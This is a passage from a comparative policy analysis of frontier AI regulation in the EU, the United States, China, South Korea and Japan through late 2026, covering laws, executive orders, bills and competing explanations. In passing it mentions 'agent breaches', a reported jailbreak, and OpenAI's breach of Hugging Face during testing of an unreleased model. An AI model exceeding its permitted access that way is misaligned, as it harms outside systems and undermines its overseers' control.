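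The European Council on Foreign Relations paper *Regulate or stagnate* (2025) argued that the AI market suffers from too few common rules, not too many. Uniform rules reduce costs for a company that sells in many countries. That is a reason to have one European law, but it has little bearing on how strict the law should be.

For some people, the delay will last beyond the new dates. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. If a company launches a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027, it could keep selling the same design for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. An applicant whom the program ranked unfairly in 2029 would have to rely on older anti-discrimination and data protection laws. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not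 changed.

Member states are also partly to blame for the problem they cited. They appointed authorities late, then voted for more time because the authorities were not ready. Applying the rules on the original date would have put pressure on them to catch up, but companies would have had to deal with the confusion in the meantime.

### The push for international rules

The EU's law does not apply to a model that a company develops and keeps in another country, even if an accident there damages European systems. European leaders have therefore sought international rules, and the agent breaches of 2026 led them to push harder.

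At the G7 summit in France in June, von der Leyen compared AI models to aircraft, which manufacturers test before flight. She called for independent bodies to evaluate models before release and for G7 countries to share information, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ ζητά κοινή γραμμή με τις ΗΠΑ* (2026). The US government had just ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two of its models, which also showed Europeans that they could suddenly lose access to American AI.

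Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told journalists in September that a global agreement to slow AI down was unrealistic because someone would always want to go faster. She preferred common security rules, for instance to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists (ABC Color, *Vicepresidenta de la CE no ve realista un acuerdo global*, 2026). Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted an international body modelled on the one that oversees nuclear technology.

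Von der Leyen and the leaders of Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada and other countries signed the Finnish President's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. The signatories ask companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. The statement goes further on evaluation than the AI Act, which gives the AI Office no routine right to test a model before release. About 30 countries had signed by early November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

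The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, were not among the original signatories. Trump had dismissed warnings about existential risk as a hoax and opposed global regulation. Virkkunen replied that the EU would keep insisting on global AI safety rules (mitk.am, 2026, *ԵՄ-ն Թրամփին. Մենք կշարունակենք պնդել գլոբալ արհեստական ինտելեկտի անվտանգության կանոնների վրա*). She has also argued that the United States is reaching similar protections through its courts and state laws (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). Laws in California and New York support her argument, but the Trump administration is trying to overturn such laws.

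Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the American midterm elections on 3 November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a Financial Times report that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact because it believed a weakened Trump would make one easier to reach. Von der Leyen saw an opportunity to discuss the subject with Congress but expected it to take time. Virkkunen said the EU was working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

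Congress may not be able to pass much AI legislation. *How the Midterms Could Deflate the AI Bubble* (Bertoldi and Buti, 2026) says that Democrats lack the 60 Senate votes most bills need and that Trump has threatened to veto laws regulating AI. A treaty would be harder still, because the president negotiates treaties and two-thirds of the Senate must approve them. ECFR's *Friendlier Congress, restless president* adds that Trump keeps wide powers over tariffs and could become less predictable in foreign policy after a midterm defeat. It still recommends that Europeans court Democrats on technology.

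Less formal agreements are moving faster. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Four days later, EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin, where they heard from Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has long warned about the dangers of AI (Euronews, *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit*, 2026). The leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027.

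In an open letter to those leaders, three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell asked the EU to back Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board. They also asked it to build its own capacity to check what developers report about their computing power and test results. The EU could start on that without American consent, at least for models sold in Europe. Verifying what happens inside American laboratories before a model is released would still depend on the companies or the US government.

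## Why the United States, China, South Korea and Japan took other routes

The US Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, so presidents have made federal policy by executive order and a few states have written the binding rules. China's internet regulator extended its control of online services to AI. South Korea and Japan both passed laws to promote the industry. South Korea's law also includes safety duties and small fines, while Japan's has no penalties.

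### American policy by executive order

President Biden's 2023 order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government but otherwise relied on voluntary commitments, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, because Congress had passed no AI law he could use. A president can cancel a predecessor's order without Congress's approval, and Trump did so on his first day back in office. In their 2024 platform, Republicans had called the order dangerous and said it hindered innovation.

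The administration then tried to minimise regulation until April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws. The announcement alarmed federal officials, and the White House began to support some safety measures, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

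Trump invited technology executives to a signing ceremony for an AI executive order on 21 May, then cancelled the event. *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, had lobbied him not to sign. Trump said he disliked the text and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The cancelled version was already supposed to be voluntary. Twelve days later he signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the present voluntary review.

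Rivalry with China influenced the United States' policy of voluntary review. A model that can break into computers matters to national security, so officials want to see it before an adversary can use it. But they also fear that compulsory tests would slow American companies down. A voluntary review serves both aims as long as the companies cooperate.

On 29 September Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and that the United States was "leading by a lot", according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). If the lead is that large, a few weeks of compulsory testing would use up little of it. His argument is stronger against rules that would delay training for many months. He also said the Justice Department and the FBI already regulate the industry. However, those agencies mostly act after someone has broken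 the law.

Six companies signed the White House accord the same day, and Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the outside auditors or what standards they will apply. The accord does state that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

### How California and New York passed their laws

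American states can regulate companies that do business with their residents unless federal law or the Constitution prevents it. California has more leverage than most because several frontier developers are headquartered there.

State senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He also thought it could give the public a false sense of security.

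Newsom then asked a group of academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener built SB 53 around these ideas and left out the duty of reasonable care, the compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed the new bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. This helps explain why California makes companies follow their own safety policies but doesn't require a particular level of safety.

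New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. She signed it in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws, on the understanding that the legislature would pass the changes.

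The industry also tried to make supporting such laws politically riskier. Leading the Future, a political fund, started with $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and an OpenAI co-founder, according to Semafor's *Debatable*. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly and was running for Congress. Wiener has since won a seat in Congress. He wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

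### The campaign against state laws

Before turning to executive orders, opponents of state AI laws tried to override them in Congress. A budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Later that year, House Republicans failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill. Their party was divided, and Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, for example, wanted a national minimum that states could exceed.

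Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, telling the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money and asked other agencies to consider withholding grants. According to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026), Trump said the country needed one national framework to keep pace with China. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states".

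Lawsuits and threats to funding can still discourage states from passing or keeping such laws. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with uses such as hiring. Colorado replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may not have been the main cause, since Colorado had already postponed the act in 2025 after businesses complained.

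In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told the FTC that the agency had no authority to do this.

Utah's House Bill 286 dealt more directly with frontier safety. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Those that ran chatbots popular with minors would also have had to publish child protection plans. The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican and a former Google employee. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable".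 A Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the state senate.

The letter probably mattered more in Utah than it would have in California, because Republican legislators have more reason to avoid a fight with Trump. Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in a June primary, by 69.5% to 30.5%, Broadband Breakfast reported. He plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session.

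Industry groups argue that a company should not have to follow 50 different rulebooks. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. By its estimate, overriding these laws with a single national rule would improve the federal budget by some $600 billion by 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. That estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

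The count also makes the problem look larger than it is for frontier safety, since most state AI laws concern other subjects. California's and New York's frontier laws are so similar that a company that complies with one has done most of the work needed to comply with the other. The industry's argument would be stronger if more states wrote frontier laws with different definitions and deadlines.

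### The FRONTIER Act

The leading federal bill began as a bipartisan compromise in which states would give up some of their powers in return for national safety rules. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its effect on state law has changed twice:

| Version | State laws it would displace |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of 4 June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, for three years |
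| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Trahan's summary of 19 November | Only laws less protective than the federal one |

More than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption from the June draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, paid for advertisements in Trahan's home state. Its president, Brad Carson, said the draft turned a floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

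The sponsors narrowed the clause in July so that it left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states. This won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft. But the bill would still have displaced much of the states' frontier AI laws. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315.

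In return, the July bill offered more federal oversight than any of the orders. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. These thresholds would cover some start-ups that California's revenue test exempts from its heavier duties. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. It could inspect their unredacted records at any time.

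The verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Neither state law contains such a standard. The standard is lenient, though, because a company that predicts enormous benefits from its model could use that prediction to justify a considerable chance of disaster.

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

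These limits address a complaint from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, and the five senators who wrote about the Anthropic case in August. Both said that officials had improvised when they restricted a developer. The bill would make its emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That should make it harder to repeat the export controls of June, but officials might still impose them by citing another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

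The changes in Trahan's November summary would make the federal rules a minimum, expand incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

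A federal minimum would remove the states' main objection, but it would also give the industry less reason to support the bill. Someone would also have to decide whether the federal or state law protects people more. Suppose a federal law required reports within 15 days and covered near misses, while a state law required them within 72 hours but only after someone had been hurt. Each would be stricter in one respect, and a court might have to choose between them.

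### Other bills in Congress

In September 2026 Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Commerce Committee chairman) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a bill that went further in some ways. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The bill would let the government block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. It would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as AI-designed biological weapons.

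A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might also gain the power to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. This resembles the duty of care that Newsom rejected in California. The negotiators disagreed about who would run the tests. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that Cruz said his committee could consider a bill only after the election.

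The text of the AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill might therefore not have applied to the incident that prompted it, OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which began during a test of an unreleased model.

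| Proposal | Main power or duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders | In House committees since 23 July; no bill text for the November changes |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Homeland Security could order a shutdown | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Senate draft | Duty of care and a power to block releases | No agreed bill; talks stalled in September |
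| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | Introduced in both chambers in September |

The introduced bills will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House from January, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They will choose which bills reach a vote and can summon company executives to testify. Lieu, who opposes a federal limit on how strict state rules can be, will join the House leadership. The election therefore made broad federal preemption of state rules less likely, at least in the form that Trump wanted.

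The Democrats would still need four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. If every member voted, they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override one of Trump's threatened vetoes.

Some Republicans may cooperate. Moran helps to lead a new House caucus on AI safety. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But legislators still disagree about preemption and about which committees should handle AI. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law would contain.

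One analyst told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to build on the legislative framework the White House published in March. But catastrophic risk is not among the framework's main subjects, which include children, electricity prices and copyright. A law that Trump would sign could therefore leave out most of what frontier regulation is meant to address.

The states may act sooner than Congress. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. On 1 December, Fiefia joined a privacy advocate and the head of CCIA to discuss federal preemption at a conference in Washington. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia was not confident Congress could pass a comprehensive law within a year, and that the privacy advocate did not expect one.

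### China's extension of content control

When ChatGPT came out, China already had a system for controlling online content. Platforms had to remove forbidden material, register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion, and label realistic synthetic images. The Cyberspace Administration could add chatbots to this system by writing new rules, without waiting for the national legislature. Its Interim Measures took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT's release.

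China's first aim was political. Article 4 of the measures prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms national unity, along with violent, obscene and false material. A chatbot can produce new prohibited text for every user, so deleting one post does not solve the problem. The regulator therefore checks services before they open to the public.

China's other aim was growth, and a 2017 government plan set the goal of making it the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The draft measures of April 2023 would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which no developer of a large model could do. The final text, which economic and science ministries also signed, instead requires companies to take effective steps to improve the data's quality. It also exempts models that companies do not offer to the public. Its Article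 3 commits the state to giving development and security equal weight.

The same concern for growth may explain why China has been slow to write a general AI law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in the plan for 2025. In August 2025 it published its "AI Plus" policy, which aims for 70% adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2027. Regulating each problem separately lets officials restrict political content firmly while leaving research alone. American limits on chip exports give them another reason to be cautious about a general law, because Chinese developers already have less computing power than their American rivals.

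China's leaders have nevertheless started to speak about frontier risks. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for early warning and emergency response. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, discusses the risk of AI helping people develop biological and chemical weapons. The revised version makes preventing loss of control over AI one of its principles.

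The framework is advice, not law. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 that resemble those from the Seoul summit. Binding measures have changed more slowly:

- Since 1 September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's data.
- Since 1 November 2025, network operators have had to report significant cyber incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure.
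- Since 1 January 2026, the Cybersecurity Law has told the state to improve AI ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The new article gives developers no specific duty to test for dangerous capabilities.

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration also proposed rules for chatbots that imitate a human personality. The rules would require a person to take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. They would extend regulation from what a chatbot says to how it affects its user, but would still concern services offered to the public.

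Chinese regulators could fairly quickly make the advice on frontier risks a condition for launching a chatbot, since technical standards already determine how companies test their services. To cover models that companies use only internally, the government would also have to end the exemption it granted in 2023.

### South Korea's light penalties

South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it on 26 December 2024 with 260 of 264 votes. The vote came three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol's brief declaration of martial law, when the parties agreed on little else. The act appealed to both sides because much of it supports the AI industry, including through provisions on data centres, training data and skilled workers. The government wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers.

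South Korean officials argued that clear rules would help the industry by giving companies certainty and the public a reason to trust their products. They adopted the EU's risk-based approach but not its penalties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. A company can be fined for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, or disobeying a government order. A developer that neglects its safety duties therefore risks a fine only if it ignores an order to correct the problem.

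The science ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the act took effect in January 2026, saying that companies needed time to prepare. In a survey by Startup Alliance, a Korean business group, 98% of AI start-ups were not ready to comply. Civil society groups, by contrast, complained that the act did too little for people harmed by AI systems.

A grace period makes sense for a start-up that does not know whether its product counts as high-impact, but is harder to justify for frontier developers, which are few, rich and already subject to similar duties in the EU. The delay had little immediate effect on these developers, however. When the act came into force, the ministry said that no existing model met the conditions for the frontier safety duties.

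### Japan's law without fines

Japan considered binding rules before it chose to promote AI instead. In February 2024 a working group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed a law that would have let the government designate developers of advanced models, require them to test for dangers and penalise them for violations. A year later, a government study group instead recommended relying on existing laws and voluntary action where possible, and regulating only where those were not enough.

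The AI Promotion Act of May 2025 followed that advice. The government worried most that Japan was falling behind. A 2024 white paper found that only 9% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China. Ministers said they wanted the country to be the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI. The act also had to reassure an anxious public without deterring companies.

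It does this mostly through planning and persuasion. A headquarters led by the Prime Minister writes a national AI plan. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government measures, but the act sets no penalty for refusing. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and offer guidance. In January 2026, for example, it asked the social network X to stop its chatbot, Grok, from making sexualised images of real people without their consent. The minister responsible said she would consider legal measures if the company did not improve.

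Japan's approach depends on companies caring about their reputation and their relations with ministries. This has often worked with Japanese firms, but it is less certain to work with American developers, which train most of the frontier models that people in Japan use. South Korea's $20,000 fine would not deter those developers, but its science ministry can order them to stop breaking the law.

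## How well the proposed explanations fit

Alarming events best explain when governments act, while the choice of instrument depends most on the legal powers they already have. No single explanation accounts for all the differences between governments.

Governments agree more about what to regulate than about how to regulate it, so the two questions need separate answers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all 20 address the same four functions in similar terms, but their legal forms differ widely. South Korea has a general statute, France and Germany get their binding rules from the EU, and the United Kingdom and Australia divide the functions among many lower-ranking instruments.

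| Explanation | Prediction | Fits best | Fits worst | Helps to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory culture | Washington trusts markets, Beijing controls content, Brussels protects rights | China | California | Instrument, mainly its subject matter |
| Precaution | The EU acts earlier and more strictly than the United States | The EU's low compute threshold | The US halt to two Anthropic models | Little |
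| Location of developers | Governments go easy on companies at home | France and Germany in 2023 | California | How strict the instrument is |
| Legal powers and vetoes | Governments use the powers they have, and vetoes block new laws | US federal government | Britain | Instrument, and partly timing |
| Expertise in government | Experts lead a government to act early, then to legislate | Britain's early testing | The EU, which legislated first | Quality of oversight |
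| Dependence on the United States | Dependent countries avoid binding rules | Britain since 2025 | The EU and South Korea | Instrument, in Britain |
| Public opinion | Governments regulate where voters want it | The EU | US federal government | Little |
| Visible incidents | Governments act soon after an alarming event | Washington after Mythos | California | Timing |

### Regulatory culture

The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues in her book *Digital Empires* that the leading digital powers have different visions of the digital economy. In an excerpt in ProMarket (2024), she calls the American model market-driven, the Chinese one state-driven and the European one rights-driven.

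China fits its label well, since its chatbot rules restrict political content but don't regulate private research. Some American policy also fits its label. In the opening section of Executive Order 14409, Trump refuses to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation".

California shares that market culture and still passed a binding law. Federal officials also departed from it within days of the order, when they made Anthropic cut off foreign users of two models. *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) linked that decision to a reported jailbreak, in which someone bypassed a model's safeguards. The Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Trump was arguing for presidential discretion rather than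 markets, and such discretion describes the events of June better than Bradford's label does.

The European label also fits imperfectly, because the four risks that every signatory of the Code of Practice must analyse mostly concern security and do not include discrimination. Bradford was writing about the whole digital economy, so these mismatches do not refute her wider account. But culture changes slowly, so it does not easily explain how US policy moved from Biden's reporting duty to deregulation and then to pre-release review in less than three years.

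### Precaution

Another common view is that Europeans regulate uncertain dangers sooner than Americans do. In *The politics of precaution*, the political scientist David Vogel compared five decades of health, safety and environmental rules. He found that American rules were stricter from 1960 to 1990 and that European rules have been stricter since, partly because European voters and campaigners pressed harder for protection. The AI Act continues this pattern. Its strictest duties start at a tenth of California's compute threshold, and legislators adopted them before any catastrophe.

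Jonathan Wiener, an American law professor, disputes the general claim. *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe* (Wiener and Rogers, 2002) found that neither was more precautionary across all risks. It tested five sets of explanations, including political systems, risk perceptions and trade protectionism, and none fully accounted for the pattern.

Comparisons like these can mislead if scholars choose only famous cases. For *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Wiener and his co-authors therefore drew 100 risks at random from a list of almost 3,000 and coded how strict European and American rules were for each year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant average difference over the period, but some evidence of a modest shift towards stricter European rules after about 1990. Trends varied by risk, and most commonly the relative strictness of the two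 sides did not change. The shift Vogel described therefore seems to be real but smaller than the prominent cases suggest.

The Jacques Delors Institute (2014) summarised a later book by Wiener and three colleagues as describing "occasional and selective" precaution, in which each side is strict about different risks. AI policy looks similar. The EU postponed its rules on hiring software but kept those on catastrophic risk. The United States took an extremely precautionary step when it withdrew two models from users because of a reported jailbreak, yet it selects models for voluntary review based only on their hacking ability.

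Wiener's account covers more cases than Vogel's partly because it predicts less. Nobody could have used it in 2023 to predict which AI risks each government would take seriously. Vogel's account has a similar weakness. A reviewer for LSE (2012) thought Vogel's factors organised the story well but explained it less well.

### Where the developers are based

Governments might regulate companies more leniently if those companies bring them jobs and taxes. The best evidence is the 2023 dispute over foundation models, when France and Germany each had a national developer to protect and pushed for codes of conduct without sanctions.

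By that logic, California should have been among the last places to regulate. But hosting the developers also gives a state power over them, because they would find it hard to leave. The companies still influenced the law. Several opposed SB 1047, and its strictest duties did not return in SB 53. Location therefore helps explain how strict California's law is, but not why the state has one. Britain and Japan pose the opposite problem, since neither has a domestically owned leading developer, yet neither has written penalties for foreign ones.

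Developers also do not always resist regulation. When Trump signed his order in June, OpenAI called for compulsory pre-release testing by CAISI, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers in a strategy paper. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggested that OpenAI had commercial reasons as well as safety concerns. Large companies can afford such reviews, which might also shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. The government still kept its scheme voluntary, so the largest developers do not always get the rules they ask for.

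### Legal powers and vetoes

A government should act faster if few people or institutions can block it, and it should prefer tools it already has. The dates of each government's first major measure largely bear this out:

| Measure | Time after ChatGPT's release | New statute needed? |
|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures take effect | Under 9 months | No |
| President Biden signs his order | 11 months | No |
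| Britain founds its testing institute | 11 months | No |
| EU AI Act enters into force | 20 months | Yes |
| South Korea passes its AI Basic Act | 25 months | Yes |
| Japan passes its AI Promotion Act | 30 months | Yes |
| California's governor signs SB 53 | 34 months | Yes |

Each government's existing powers also shaped the instruments it used. An American president can instruct federal agencies far more easily than Congress can pass a law, so federal policy has consisted of orders and agreements. The EU can write rules for its market but has little authority over national security, so it began with a statute rather than a laboratory. France and Germany preferred self-regulation, but as EU members they now have binding rules. Britain could choose its own approach because it had left the EU.

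Britain is also the main problem for this explanation. Having few vetoes lets a government move quickly but does not make it want to. After the 2024 election, the prime minister had a large majority in the House of Commons and a manifesto promise to legislate, and he faced as few vetoes as almost any leader in this comparison. The EU needed the agreement of its Parliament and most of its member states, yet it did pass a law.

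### Expertise inside government

Governments that employ people who can test models might notice dangers earlier and then write better laws. Britain fits only the first part of this explanation. Its experts started testing early, and a letter from AISI in November 2026 helped turn Burnham's attention to AI. Barker quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thought it took both that letter and the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get the prime minister "truly exercised". But after three years of testing, Britain still had no frontier AI statute.

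The EU worked in the opposite order. According to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico, the unit that supervises the most capable models had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, while outside experts drafted the Code. The head the Commission appointed in January 2026 has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. According to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, the work will probably need more than 150 people, about four times as many as the unit had in August 2026, and EU pay scales make it hard to compete with private employers.

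These two cases show that expertise and legislation do not always go together. Britain had already decided not to legislate quickly, so it needed another way to find out what the models could do. Its expertise may therefore be part of the approach it chose rather than a reason for choosing it. Expertise probably affects how well oversight works more than what form it takes.

### Dependence on the United States

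A country that relies on American models has reason to avoid rules that might annoy the US government or delay access to those models. Britain has avoided such rules since early 2025, when ministers postponed their promised bill. After AISI regained early access to American models in October 2026, Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last. He said a country in Britain's position must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

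*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, warned that overly strict rules could deny people the benefits of AI without reducing global risks much. It also considered that the Trump administration might treat foreign rules for American models as overreach. The paper still favoured tailored rules for frontier developers, so dependence on American models does not necessarily rule out regulation. Dependence also cannot explain Britain's original choice, since Sunak put testing before legislation when President Biden was himself imposing reporting duties on developers.

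The EU relies on many of the same models and faced explicit tariff threats, but it kept its rules for their developers. Its larger market may have made it bolder. South Korea lacks that advantage and depends on the United States for its defence, but it also passed binding duties, with small fines. American pressure may affect enforcement more than legislation. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests.

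### Public opinion and visible incidents

If governments followed their voters, the strictest rules would be in the countries where people most want them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary policies that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature mattered.

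Respondents favoured policies that put safety first over those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points. This preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. Respondents in all three countries also preferred government authority to company self-regulation. General support for regulating AI was higher in Britain and the United States than in Germany, although Germany is the only one of the three with binding nationwide rules for frontier developers, which come from the EU. Lundgren and Tallberg concluded that US policy was the least consistent with what the public wanted.

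The experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so it did not directly measure opinion on frontier safety. Even so, opinion in these three countries is too similar to explain why their laws differ so much. People may also support regulation without caring enough for it to affect their vote.

Sudden events explain timing better. Trump signed his order less than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) names Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the catalyst. A credible demonstration of what the model could do was enough to prompt the order, even though it had not caused a disaster.

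Mythos cannot explain the form of the order, however. Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that an early draft would have made review compulsory. The version Trump declined to sign in May allowed 90 days of government access, and the final one allowed up to 30. The danger was the same throughout, so lobbying and the president's own views are more likely to explain the changes.

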